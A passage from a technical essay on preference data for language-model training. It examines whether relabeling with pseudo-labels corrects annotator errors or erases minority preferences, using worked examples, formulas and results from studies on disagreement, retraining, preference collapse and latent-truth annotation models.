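Agreement with held-out human labels also rewards the majority view when each pair has only one label, even though this measure seems to need no judge. In the grief example, a model that always predicts "gentle" matches 70% of the labels. A model that predicts "blunt" at random 30% of the time, in line with the vote share, matches only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. Without information about who is labeling, no model can be expected to do better than 70%.

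Tao and Li consider this kind of accuracy a questionable measure because human preferences are noisy. They contrast their findings with earlier work on weak supervision, which used accuracy and found that models trained on weak labels fell noticeably short. Using a gold reward model instead may be reasonable, but it assumes that that model is a better guide than the human labels, which is close to what the comparison is supposed to establish.

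The accuracy figures for RLTHF have a more basic problem, because they measure agreement with labels that an earlier reward model had altered. If that model had reversed a person's sincere choice, the original choice counted as wrong before the experiment began.

RewardBench, which He and colleagues used, contains 2,985 comparisons from 23 sources. Its creators built the comparisons semi-automatically and checked them by hand. Liu and colleagues compared 31 reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80% to over 90% did not consistently improve results on newer benchmarks. A RewardBench score within two points of a full-label model's is therefore weak evidence that self-training predicts contested preferences equally well.

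### Scoring against individual annotators

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argued that researchers who model disagreement should also account for it in their scores. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to do this that also discounts annotators' slips. They wanted to compare a model's answer with each annotator's primary label, the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times with no memory of their earlier answers. They applied the method to tasks such as spotting toxic comments, but the formulas apply equally well to preference pairs when there are two possible labels.

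1. Researchers ask annotators the same question twice and measure $r$, the rate at which people contradict themselves. If a person departs from their primary label with probability $p$, then $r = 2p(1-p)$, which gives $p = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$.
2. They correct the observed vote share $v$ for these departures. The corrected share is $v^* = \frac{v-p}{1-2p}$, kept between 0 and 1.
3. They draw labels at random in proportion to the corrected share and score the model against each of them.

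The main example is a dataset of 1.8 million online comments, each rated by 4 to 10 people, with about 100,000 repeat labels. Where 55% to 60% of annotators had called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so $p$ is 17.6%. Correcting for these slips changes a 6 to 4 vote into a 65% to 35% split, which still leaves more than a third of annotators firmly disagreeing with the majority.

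Gordon and colleagues then scored an imaginary classifier that always gives the majority answer. It would score perfectly under the conventional method, which compares each answer with the majority label. The table shows its accuracy against individual labels.

| Task | Raw labels | After discounting slips |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the meaning of a word | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Recognizing objects in images | 90.1% | 91.1% |
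| Rating adult content | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Judging the credibility of articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |

How much of the disagreement is error varies with the task. Slips account for about three quarters of the classifier's shortfall on word meanings, about a quarter on credibility, and only 2% on adult content. For toxicity, the researchers also tested a real model using ROC AUC, the probability that it ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. Its score fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726 against the corrected individual labels.

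The correction is rough. Three of the four tasks in the table had no repeat labels, so Gordon and colleagues estimated $p$ from patterns across annotators. They checked the method on 577 comments that at least one person had labeled three or more times. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between the majority classifier's uncorrected accuracy and its accuracy based on each person's most frequent answer.

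Consistency is also an imperfect sign of a considered judgment. An annotator who misreads the instructions the same way every time appears to have a firm opinion, and switching between two answers can appear careless even when the annotator finds both acceptable.

Even so, repeat labels would distinguish the extreme cases in the grief example. If everyone prefers the gentle response but slips 30% of the time, annotators contradict themselves on 42% of repeated questions, and correcting for slips raises the gentle response's vote share from 70% to 100%. If 30% of people firmly prefer bluntness and nobody slips, annotators never contradict themselves, and the share stays at 70%.

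### Scores that would separate the two readings

Three scores could show whether relabeling removed errors or erased legitimate disagreement. The table lists the results we would expect under each explanation in the grief example, assuming self-training produces a model that is always gentle and training on the original labels produces one that is blunt 30% of the time.

| Score | If the 30 labels were slips | If the 30 labels were sincere |
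|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per annotator | The pseudo-labels match about 70% of each person's labels | They match all the labels of 70 people and none of the other 30 |
| Win rate per group | Every group prefers the always-gentle model | People who want bluntness prefer the other model |
| Match to corrected vote share | The corrected share is 100%, and the pseudo-labels match it | The corrected share is 70%, and the pseudo-labels overstate it by 30 points |

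Average accuracy per annotator is 70% on both readings, so the important difference is how much accuracy varies between annotators. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) averages the annotators' individual scores, so that those who labeled the most items don't dominate the result. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) does the same.

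That average can still hide poor accuracy for dissenters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models built to predict individual annotators' labels and found larger errors for people who disagreed more with the others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement raised the average squared error by more than 200 on a 100-point scale. The amount of training data per annotator made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not fix the problem. A study of relabeling would need to report model accuracy for dissenters separately.

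Researchers could measure win rates per group by sorting people by their choices on one set of pairs, then having them compare the two final models on new prompts. A loss in one group would be direct evidence of erasure. It would not settle whether the loss was acceptable, because group scores show disparities but don't determine which outcomes are fair (*Beyond Consensus*, 2026).

Matching the vote share requires several annotators per pair, plus repeat labels to correct for slips. Without the correction, the share is 70% whether the minority votes are errors or legitimate disagreement. This score is better suited to checking labels than to setting a target for the final model, which still has to give each user one response. If the model can't tell who wants bluntness, being blunt with a random 30% of users would please fewer people than always being gentle.

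Neither Afzali and colleagues nor Tao and Li report any of these scores. They could not have computed the scores from HH-RLHF, because the public dataset records one choice per pair and does not identify the annotator.

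## What relabeling does to random mistakes and to a divided population

A model can correct errors in the labels it learned from if those errors are random. In the grief example, suppose everyone prefers the gentle response, but annotators choose the other one by mistake 30% of the time. The chance that at least half of 100 annotators make this mistake is less than 1 in 10,000. A model that learns a single pattern from these pairs will almost certainly learn the right one, and its labels will be better than the ones it trained on.

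### Averaging out random flips

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*. A hard label, like most pseudo-labels, names a class without giving a probability. In their setting, each item is a list $x$ of $d$ numbers with a true label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Each label has a probability $p$, below one half, of being flipped, regardless of the item or the other flips.

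1. The initial model is the average of the $n$ training items, each multiplied by its noisy label: $\theta_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{y}_i x_i$. It classifies a new item by the sign of $\langle x, \theta_0\rangle$.
2. The initial model relabels the training items, and the same average with the new labels gives the retrained model.

On average, the flips shrink $\theta_0$ by a factor of $1-2p$ but don't change its direction. The remaining error is random and shrinks as $n$ grows. The initial model therefore correctly classifies most items far from the boundary, including many that were mislabeled, and makes most of its mistakes near the boundary.

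Das and colleagues proved that retraining improves accuracy when $n$ and $d$ are large, $p$ is close enough to one half, and

$$m \log m \;\lesssim\; n \;\lesssim\; m\,d, \qquad \text{with } m = \frac{d}{(1-2p)^2},$$

where $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors, including some that depend on the spread and separation of the classes. The lower limit makes sense because relabeling should help only once the initial model is more accurate than the labels it learned from, and noise makes that expensive. The factor $1/(1-2p)^2$ is about 6 when 30% of labels are wrong and 100 when 45% are. The upper limit may be an artifact of the proof.

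How much retraining helps depends heavily on the distance between the classes. In a simulated example, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. When the classes were closer together, with the same noise and number of items, retraining did not improve accuracy.

Preference labels fit this theorem only partly. Pairs with a clear winner correspond to items far from the boundary, and for those the theorem supports the view that relabeling removes errors. But Tao and Li's annotator disagreed with people mostly on close pairs, where retraining helps least. Annotators' mistakes also probably aren't independent of the pair, since a long and confusing response is easier to misread.

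The theorem also assumes that every item has a true label. That is reasonable for the application Das and colleagues had in mind, label differential privacy, in which a developer deliberately randomizes some labels so that nobody can infer the original ones. The original labels serve as the truth in that setting, but with preference labels, people dispute whether each item has one true label.

In their image-classification experiments, the heaviest noise level on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, left only 33% of the given labels correct. A model trained on these labels labeled 59% of the same images correctly. Retraining on all of the model's labels raised test accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%, while retraining only on the 31% of images where the model's label matched the given one raised it to 63.8%. In preference data, this kind of filter would delete a dissenting label, whereas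 retraining on all of the model's labels would reverse it, so the minority view would disappear from the training data either way.

In Tao and Li's experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 68.1% of the given labels were correct at the lightest noise level, compared with 66.5% of the model's labels. Retraining on the model's labels still raised test accuracy from 55.8% to 57.0%. A model's own mistakes probably follow a pattern and so disrupt training less than random ones, which may help explain the improvement. If so, pseudo-labels can produce a better model without being more accurate than the labels they replace.

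### Mistakes that share a cause

Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that most annotators make. If they pick the longer response without reading either one closely, a weak annotator trained on their labels learns the habit and applies it to every pair.

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied systematic errors of this kind. They used small language models and people working under a time limit as unreliable supervisors for school mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following. Mathematical answers and database queries can be checked, so whether a label for either is wrong doesn't depend on anyone's values.

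The labels in these experiments were demonstrations, complete example answers for a model to imitate. In iterative label refinement, a model first trains on the unreliable demonstrations and proposes new answers to the training questions. The unreliable supervisor compares each new answer with the old one, and the better-rated answer becomes the demonstration. The model then retrains on the updated set. Ye and colleagues found that this worked better than using the comparisons for DPO.

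The comparison step was essential, since replacing demonstrations with the model's answers without it made performance worse. Even an unreliable judge added information that the model did not have. Confidence weighting has no such step, so nobody rechecks a pair after the weak annotator contradicts a person. RLTHF comes closer, since it sends doubtful pairs back for human labels.

The case for error removal is strong when annotators' mistakes are independent and one response is clearly better. It is weaker when annotators share a bad habit, and the theorem does not cover deliberate disagreement.

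### One dataset from two populations

Suppose the labels on the 100 grief pairs could have arisen in two ways. In the random-mistake case, everyone prefers the gentle response, but annotators mark the wrong one 30% of the time. In the divided-population case, annotators make no mistakes, but 30% of people prefer the blunt response. In both cases, a different, randomly chosen person labels each pair, and the dataset does not record who.

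In both worlds, each label is "gentle" with probability 0.7, independently of the others, so no algorithm can determine from the labels which world produced them, however many pairs it is given. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit, in which one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Asking the same people the same questions again would distinguish random mistakes from disagreement, but most datasets lack such repeats.

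The effect of relabeling follows from the loss. Let $g$ be the score lead of the gentle response over the blunt one, and suppose training can adjust it freely. Human labels, unweighted pseudo-labels and confidence-weighted pseudo-labels move $g$ at these average rates:

$$\text{human: } 0.7 - \sigma(g), \qquad \text{pseudo: } 1 - \sigma(g), \qquad \text{weighted: } C\,(1 - \sigma(g)).$$

With human labels, the rate reaches zero when $\sigma(g) = 0.7$, at $g = \ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Beyond that point, the labels for the blunt response outweigh those for the gentle one, and the lead shrinks. With pseudo-labels, every pair favors the gentle response, so the lead grows without limit.

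If a weak annotator gives the gentle response a 70% chance, the formula of Afzali and colleagues assigns these pairs a weight of $C = 0.4$, which multiplies the rate by 0.4 but does not create a stopping point. The table shows the share of people the model would predict prefer the gentle response, starting from 50%. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, which is small.

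| Training time | Human labels | Pseudo-labels, weight 0.4 | Pseudo-labels, no weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 79% | 90% |
| 100 | 70% | 97% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

The weight means that the same lead takes 2.5 times as long to reach. It never brings back the missing 30%.

Early in training, though, weighting does better than the table suggests. At $g = 0$, human labels move the lead at a rate of $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$, and weighted pseudo-labels move it at $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. The rates match for any vote share if the weak annotator's confidence equals that share. DPO always starts at $g = 0$ because the model is initially identical to its frozen copy. The first updates from weighted pseudo-labels are therefore the average of what human labels would produce, without the randomness of individual labels. The weighted model drifts toward unanimity only later, as the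 lead grows.

This may partly explain why weighting works so well, and the explanation doesn't require the human labels to be wrong. It also means the harm to a minority depends on how long and how hard the model is trained. A short run with weights might keep most of the balance of opinion, while a long one would lose it.

Whether losing it counts as harm depends on why the labels disagree. If annotators made random slips, stopping at 0.85 is a flaw, because the model still predicts that 30% of people want bluntness when nobody does. If the population is divided, 0.85 is correct and moving past it is a distortion.

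### The human-labeled baseline merges people too

The baseline does not serve the 30% well either. It learns one score per response, so it has to combine everyone's preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out how in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity or a momentary lapse.

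They showed that when hidden context is present, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to the other responses:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn response to the same prompt and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$.

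Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, slightly changing any one score cannot reduce the loss. This requires each response's average predicted win rate to equal its average actual win rate, which is its Borda count. A response's average predicted win rate increases with its score, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The result holds for unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score, so real reward models follow it only approximately.

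The Borda count reflects how many people prefer a response but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it benefits users by an average of $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units, but 80% of them prefer a response that omits it, so training on the human labels teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

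This problem doesn't normally arise when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, because the Borda ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit. Ordinary slips can fit that description, but preferences tied to income or culture generally don't, because they affect some responses much more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

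In HH-RLHF, annotators labeled half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A model trained on the combined data doesn't see which instruction applied, so the instruction is hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful response.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness labels |
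|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model is a compromise between two instructions that sometimes conflict. This complicates the argument about self-training on the combined data, because an annotator whose label contradicts the common pattern may have been following the other instruction rather than making a mistake or expressing a minority opinion.

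Researchers measure the loss from merging as distortion, the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the trained model delivers. Halpern and colleagues report that when each person makes one comparison, every method has some distortion in the worst case. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) attributes the most severe losses under RLHF to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the starting model tends to produce, not to RLHF itself. Self-training on an existing dataset uses the same pairs as the baseline, so most of that mismatch remains.

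### From a small lead to a single response

A language model trained with a reward model that has learned the correct 70% can still almost never give the blunt response. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse. Suppose 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, and the reward model represents this split exactly. The majority response then gets a slightly higher reward, so a language model trained only to maximize reward does best by giving that response every time.

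The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model prevents complete collapse but does not preserve the vote share. With the penalty, the ideal result is

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} = \frac{p_0(A)}{p_0(B)}\, e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. DPO aims at the same result. The table applies the formula to the grief example with human labels, so the reward lead is 0.85.

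| Starting model's share of gentle responses | Final share, $\beta = 1$ | Final share, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 90% | 99.99% |

The final share equals the vote share in only one cell of the table, where $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model gives both responses equally often. If $\beta$ is 1 but the starting model leans toward bluntness, the trained model still gives the blunt response most of the time, even though only a minority voted for it. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, the human-labeled model is gentle almost every time. Assuming that training on the original labels yields a model that is blunt 30% of the time therefore favors the baseline.

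Xiao and colleagues derived collapse for a reward model that represents people's preferences perfectly, so it can happen without label errors or a poor reward model. Their derivation assumes that the language model is flexible enough to reach the exact optimum and that training finds it. With the penalty in place, complete collapse also requires a starting model that gives one of the two responses a share near 0% or 100%. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, which Xiao and colleagues say reduces the bias without removing it.

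They checked the condition on the starting model with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by generating two responses to each prompt and comparing the probabilities the model gave them. One response was often vastly more probable than the other, perhaps because the probability of a text shrinks quickly with its length. This is weaker evidence about opinions than it looks, because a gentle response can be worded in countless ways. A model can give one wording a far higher probability than a particular blunt response and still produce many blunt responses overall.

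Xiao and colleagues proposed a different penalty that rewards varied responses and is designed to reproduce the reward model's probabilities. It cut their measure of the mismatch by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. But it can preserve only the disagreement that the reward model still represents. If pseudo-labels have pushed the predicted share to 99.9%, a model that matches the reward model perfectly gives the blunt response 0.1% of the time.

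### What self-training removes beyond that

If the human-labeled model is already gentle 99.98% of the time, relabeling can hardly change how it responds to the grieving user. The extra information lost is how far one response outscores another, which matters when preferences conflict.

Suppose 70% of people prefer a gentle response to a blunt one that is otherwise the same, and 90% prefer an accurate response to a slightly inaccurate one. One response to a question is gentle but slightly inaccurate, and another is blunt but accurate. If the model learns a separate score for each quality and adds them up, training on human labels gives the first response a lead of 0.85 for gentleness and the second a lead of 2.20 for accuracy, so the accurate response scores higher by 1.35.

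Unweighted pseudo-labels treat both preferences as unanimous, so after the same amount of training, gentleness and accuracy have equal leads and the two responses tie. Confidence weighting preserves some of the difference, because accuracy gets a weight of 0.8 and gentleness only 0.4. At a training time of 100, the accurate response is ahead by about 0.72, roughly half its original lead.

If annotators make more mistakes when judging tone, equal leads may be right. But if 30% of people really want bluntness, relabeling has overstated the preference for gentleness, so the final model will sometimes choose a less accurate response.

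Relabeling can also change which response ranks first, depending on how the labeling works. Suppose 55 of 100 people rank three responses gentle, mixed, blunt, and the other 45 rank them mixed, blunt, gentle. The mixed response offers sympathy and then a straight answer.

| Response | Average share that prefers it (Borda) | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 55% | 2 |
| Mixed | 72.5% | 1 |
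| Blunt | 22.5% | 0 |

Training on individual human labels puts the mixed response first, because nobody ranks it last. If a project instead takes a majority vote on every pair before training, the gentle response comes first, and the 45 people who rank it last lose a compromise acceptable to everyone. Halpern and colleagues point out that many prominent projects take such votes, and that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win.

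Afzali and colleagues' weak annotator should avoid this problem. It is a reward model, so in the ideal case it has learned the Borda ranking and labels every pair to match. It would mark the mixed response as better than the gentle one, even though 55% of people prefer the gentle one. A labeling model that predicts the more popular response separately for each pair would favor the gentle response.

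Chance also matters when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of people prefer one response and a project collects 31 labels, the less popular response will be ahead in the sample about 29% of the time. A model that relabels every pair to match the sample's majority would then favor the response that most people like less. Confidence weighting reduces this risk, since a narrow lead normally means low confidence. Preference datasets contain far more than 31 pairs, but they may contain only a few dozen about any one kind of situation.

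Repeated self-labeling can make such an accident permanent. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied a method in which a model answers a question several times, treats its most frequent answer as correct, and trains on that. The model eventually settles on one answer to each question, and on hard questions that answer is often wrong. When two answers are almost equally common at the start, random variation in the first few rounds largely determines which one wins. In one simulated example, the answer that started second won 30% of the time.

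Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the 1,792 decided questions that they kept training on, the leading answer was never overtaken. These were multiple-choice questions with correct answers, not preferences, but the feedback loop resembles that of methods in which a model relabels data for itself over several rounds. A separate weak annotator that labels the data once has no such loop, so it can pass on an accidental lead without amplifying it.

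### Unequal gains

Even where every item has a correct answer, self-training helps some groups more than others. *The Rich Get Richer* (Zhu, Luo and Liu, 2021) studies semi-supervised learning, the broader family of methods that train on a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. A model that starts out accurate on a group gives that group mostly correct pseudo-labels and improves further, but if it starts out poor, its pseudo-labels are mostly worse and training on them can reinforce its mistakes. The paper's theoretical bound on the final error therefore includes the initial model's error, multiplied by the share of the data that the model labeled itself.

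To compare groups, they defined the benefit ratio of a group $G$ as

$$\text{BR}(G) = \frac{a_{\text{semi}}(G) - a_{\text{baseline}}(G)}{a_{\text{ideal}}(G) - a_{\text{baseline}}(G)}.$$

Here $a_{\text{baseline}}$ is accuracy after training on the small labeled set, $a_{\text{semi}}$ is accuracy after adding the unlabeled data, and $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is accuracy when every example has its correct label. A ratio of 1 means self-training did as well as full labeling, and a negative ratio means it lowered the group's accuracy. He and colleagues report that self-training closed about three quarters of the gap for Gemma-2B, which is an overall ratio of about 0.75. Even when the overall ratio is that high, the ratio for one group can be negative.

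On CIFAR-10, with fewer labels for some classes than others, accuracy rose for automobiles, which started high, and fell for dogs, which started low. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to detect toxic comments and grouped the comments by the race they mentioned. The table gives benefit ratios in percent for 400 labeled comments drawn at random, and for 800 labeled comments with the groups balanced in both the labeled and unlabeled data.

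| Race mentioned | Toxic, 400 random | Non-toxic, 400 random | Toxic, 800 balanced | Non-toxic, 800 balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 24.7 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 3.9 |
| Black | 21.8 | −8.3 | 25.0 | 10.7 |
| Latino | 28.2 | −13.8 | 7.7 | 16.7 |
| White | −9.6 | 29.5 | 24.0 | 20.0 |

Self-training with the random sample made the model more likely to flag harmless comments that mentioned Black or Latino people. With more labels and balanced groups, every ratio was positive, and the standard deviation of the ratios fell from 19.3 to 7.6 points.

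The figures are stronger evidence that gains are uneven than that any particular group loses. When Zhu and colleagues balanced only the labeled data, the ratio for toxic comments mentioning white people rose from −9.6% to 33.9%. When they used 400 labels and balanced all the data, the group with a negative ratio was non-toxic comments mentioning white people, which had one of the highest ratios in the random sample.

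These results measure accuracy on labels that Zhu and colleagues treat as correct, not differences in values. The groups are the people mentioned in the comments, not the annotators, so a high benefit ratio for comments about Black people would be compatible with a model that consistently overrules Black annotators. Gordon and colleagues also found that much of the disagreement about toxicity remained after they discounted slips, so some of the "correct" labels are majority opinions.

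The benefit ratio would not measure the loss in the divided world. The model trained on a few labels, the self-trained model and the model trained on all the labels would each rank the gentle response first. All three would therefore have zero accuracy on the choices of the 30% who want bluntness, making the ratio zero divided by zero. The ratio could reflect the loss only if the ideal model in its formula had information about who is asking.

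## Annotation models that assume one true answer

If several people label the same items and the dataset records who gave each label, latent-truth models can estimate how reliable each person is without an answer key. These models assume that each item has one hidden correct label, which annotators report with varying reliability. They often produce better labels than a majority vote, but they treat every disagreement as an error by at least one annotator.

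### Estimating the truth and the annotators together

The standard latent-truth model comes from medicine. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to measure how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true answers. In their model, item $i$ has a hidden true label $T_i$, and $\pi_t$ is the share of items whose true label is $t$. Each annotator $j$ has a confusion matrix, a table in which the entry $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the probability that the annotator answers $k$ when the truth is $t$.

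The model assumes that annotators err independently of one another once the truth is fixed, so the probabilities of their labels multiply. The likelihood of the whole dataset is

$$L = \prod_{i} \sum_{t} \pi_t \prod_{j \in A_i} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}},$$

where $A_i$ is the set of people who labeled item $i$ and $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave it. The sum runs over every possible truth because nobody observed the real one.

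The true labels and the confusion matrices are each easy to estimate once the other is known. Expectation–maximization (EM) therefore starts with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and uses it to estimate the matrices. It then re-estimates the labels from those matrices and repeats both steps.

1. **Estimate the truth given the reliabilities.** The probability that item $i$ has true label $t$ is
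$$\gamma_{it} = \frac{\pi_t \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_{t'} \pi_{t'} \prod_{j} C^{(j)}_{t',\,y_{ij}}}.$$
2. **Estimate the reliabilities given the truth.** The new $C^{(j)}_{tk}$ is the share of annotator $j$'s items with true label $t$ that the annotator labeled $k$, counting each item in proportion to $\gamma_{it}$. The new $\pi_t$ is the average of $\gamma_{it}$ over all items.

No step lowers the likelihood, and the estimates eventually settle. They may settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

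This procedure can overrule a majority. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, three annotators label an item 1, 1 and 2, and only 20% of items are truly 1. The first two annotators often answer 1 when the truth is 2, in 40% and 30% of cases. The third is right 90% of the time when the truth is 1 and 80% of the time when it is 2. The two possible truths then have these relative weights:

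$$\text{truth 1: } 0.2 \times 0.75 \times 0.65 \times 0.1 = 0.00975, \qquad \text{truth 2: } 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.0768.$$

Label 2 therefore has a probability of 89%, although two of the three people chose label 1. Its probability would still be 66% if both labels were equally common.

With preference pairs, the order of the responses is usually arbitrary, so one reliability per annotator can replace the confusion matrix. If annotator $j$ is right with probability $a_j$, and neither response is favored in advance, the model becomes a weighted vote in which each person's vote has the weight

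$$\ln \frac{a_j}{1-a_j}.$$

In the weighted vote, an annotator who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and one who guesses has a weight of zero. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 79% of the time. The weighted vote always follows the best annotator, so it is right 90% of the time. Weighting helps only when annotators differ in accuracy, because equal weights give the same result as a majority vote.

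Passonneau and Carpenter used the full model to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowd workers per item, at less than half the cost of conventional annotation. The model estimated high certainty for most labels, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. These estimates are only as trustworthy as the model's assumptions, but those assumptions are fairly safe for word meaning, since Gordon and colleagues found that majority answers to such questions matched nearly all individual labels.

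Two later models each change one part of this. MACE (2013), designed for spamming annotators, assumes that each label is either the truth or spam, and that spam follows the annotator's habits, such as always clicking the first option. GLAD (2009) adds item difficulty by setting the probability of a correct label to $\sigma(\alpha_j \beta_i)$, where $\alpha_j$ is the annotator's ability and $\beta_i$ is larger for easier items. On a very hard item, $\beta_i$ is close to zero, so even able annotators are close to guessing. GLAD therefore penalizes annotators less for disagreeing about hard items, but it still treats a question that divides people as a hard question with a right answer.

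### A steady minority gets no vote

An invented example shows how these models treat consistent disagreement. Ten people label the same 20 preference pairs and all agree on 10 of them. On the other 10, the same three people always disagree with the other seven because they like blunt answers.

EM starts from the majority vote, so the choices of the seven count as the truth on all 20 pairs. Add-one smoothing adds one imaginary correct label and one imaginary wrong label to each person's record, which prevents infinite weights. Each of the seven has an accuracy of $21/22$ and a weight of $\ln 21 \approx 3.04$. Each of the three has an accuracy of

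$$\frac{10+1}{20+2} = 0.5, \qquad \text{and a weight of } \ln \frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0.$$

The weight applies to every pair, so the three dissenters have no influence even where they agree with everyone else. Annotators who dissent more often get a negative weight.

| Pairs on which the three dissent | Estimated accuracy | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
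| 15 | 0.27 | −0.98 |

With a weight of −0.98, each vote counts as evidence against the response it supports. Further rounds of EM change almost nothing, because the seven other votes already make the majority's answer nearly certain. If the order of the responses is random, a full confusion matrix wouldn't help either, because the dissenters would be "wrong" equally often whichever response is the true winner.

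Starting EM from the dissenters' answers reverses the result. The three dissenters get an estimated accuracy of $21/22$, the other seven get 0.5 and a weight of zero, and further rounds don't change this. The likelihood is much higher for the solution in which the seven are right, but only because that solution treats three people's labels as guesses, rather than seven people's.

The example assumes that each pair has one true answer and that people's errors are independent given that answer. The retraining theorem of Das and colleagues rests on both assumptions too. Perspectivists reject the first, but in this example the labels contradict the second. If the three dissenters were guessing, the chance that they would give identical answers on all 20 pairs would be about one in a trillion. Checking which annotators agree with each other would immediately reveal the group, but the model has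 no parameter for groups.

The group might deserve a weight of zero, though, because three people who always pick the longer response would produce the same pattern, as would one person with three accounts. Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model can't tell truth from lies when too many annotators are adversarial. For much the same reason, it can't distinguish a shared opinion from a shared bad habit.

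### Latent truth inside preference training

In 2009, Raykar, Yu and colleagues described an algorithm that learns from several experts without a gold standard by evaluating the experts and estimating the hidden labels. Recent methods for preference data follow the same idea but use the language model's own predictions to help judge the labels.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that a "noise-free preference" lies behind every label and that annotator $k$ reports it correctly with probability $\eta_k$. They named their method Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization (RE-PO), after earlier versions under the titles Robust Preference Optimization and Latent Collective Preference Optimization. If the language model gives the labeled winner a probability $p$ of being truly better, the probability that the label is correct is

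$$w = \frac{p\,\eta_k}{p\,\eta_k + (1-p)(1-\eta_k)}.$$

The model then trains on each pair, giving weight $w$ to the annotator's label and $1-w$ to the opposite label. The new $\eta_k$ is the average of $w$ over the annotator's labels. When $w$ is below one half, the model trains mostly on the opposite of the annotator's label.

Cao and colleagues proved that $\eta_k$ converges to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1, provided that the language model's probabilities already match the true preferences and aren't all exactly one half. The update leaves the true reliability unchanged, and this is the only such value because the log-likelihood curves downward everywhere in $\eta_k$. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a fixed language model. It also assumes a noise-free preference, so it can't show that one exists.

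In practice, the language model keeps learning from the reweighted labels, and an idealized calculation shows how this can affect a minority of annotators. Suppose everyone agrees on half of the pairs, and the model gives the agreed winner a probability of 99%. On the other half, 70% of annotators always prefer the gentle response and 30% always prefer the blunt one. The model starts by giving the gentle response a probability of 70% on these contested pairs. In each round, the estimates of annotator reliability converge fully before the model fits the reweighted labels on the contested pairs.

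| Round | Predicted share preferring gentle | Estimated reliability of the 30% | Weight on their "blunt" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 87% | 0.74 |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 88% | 57% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 95% | 52% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99% | 50% | 0.01 |

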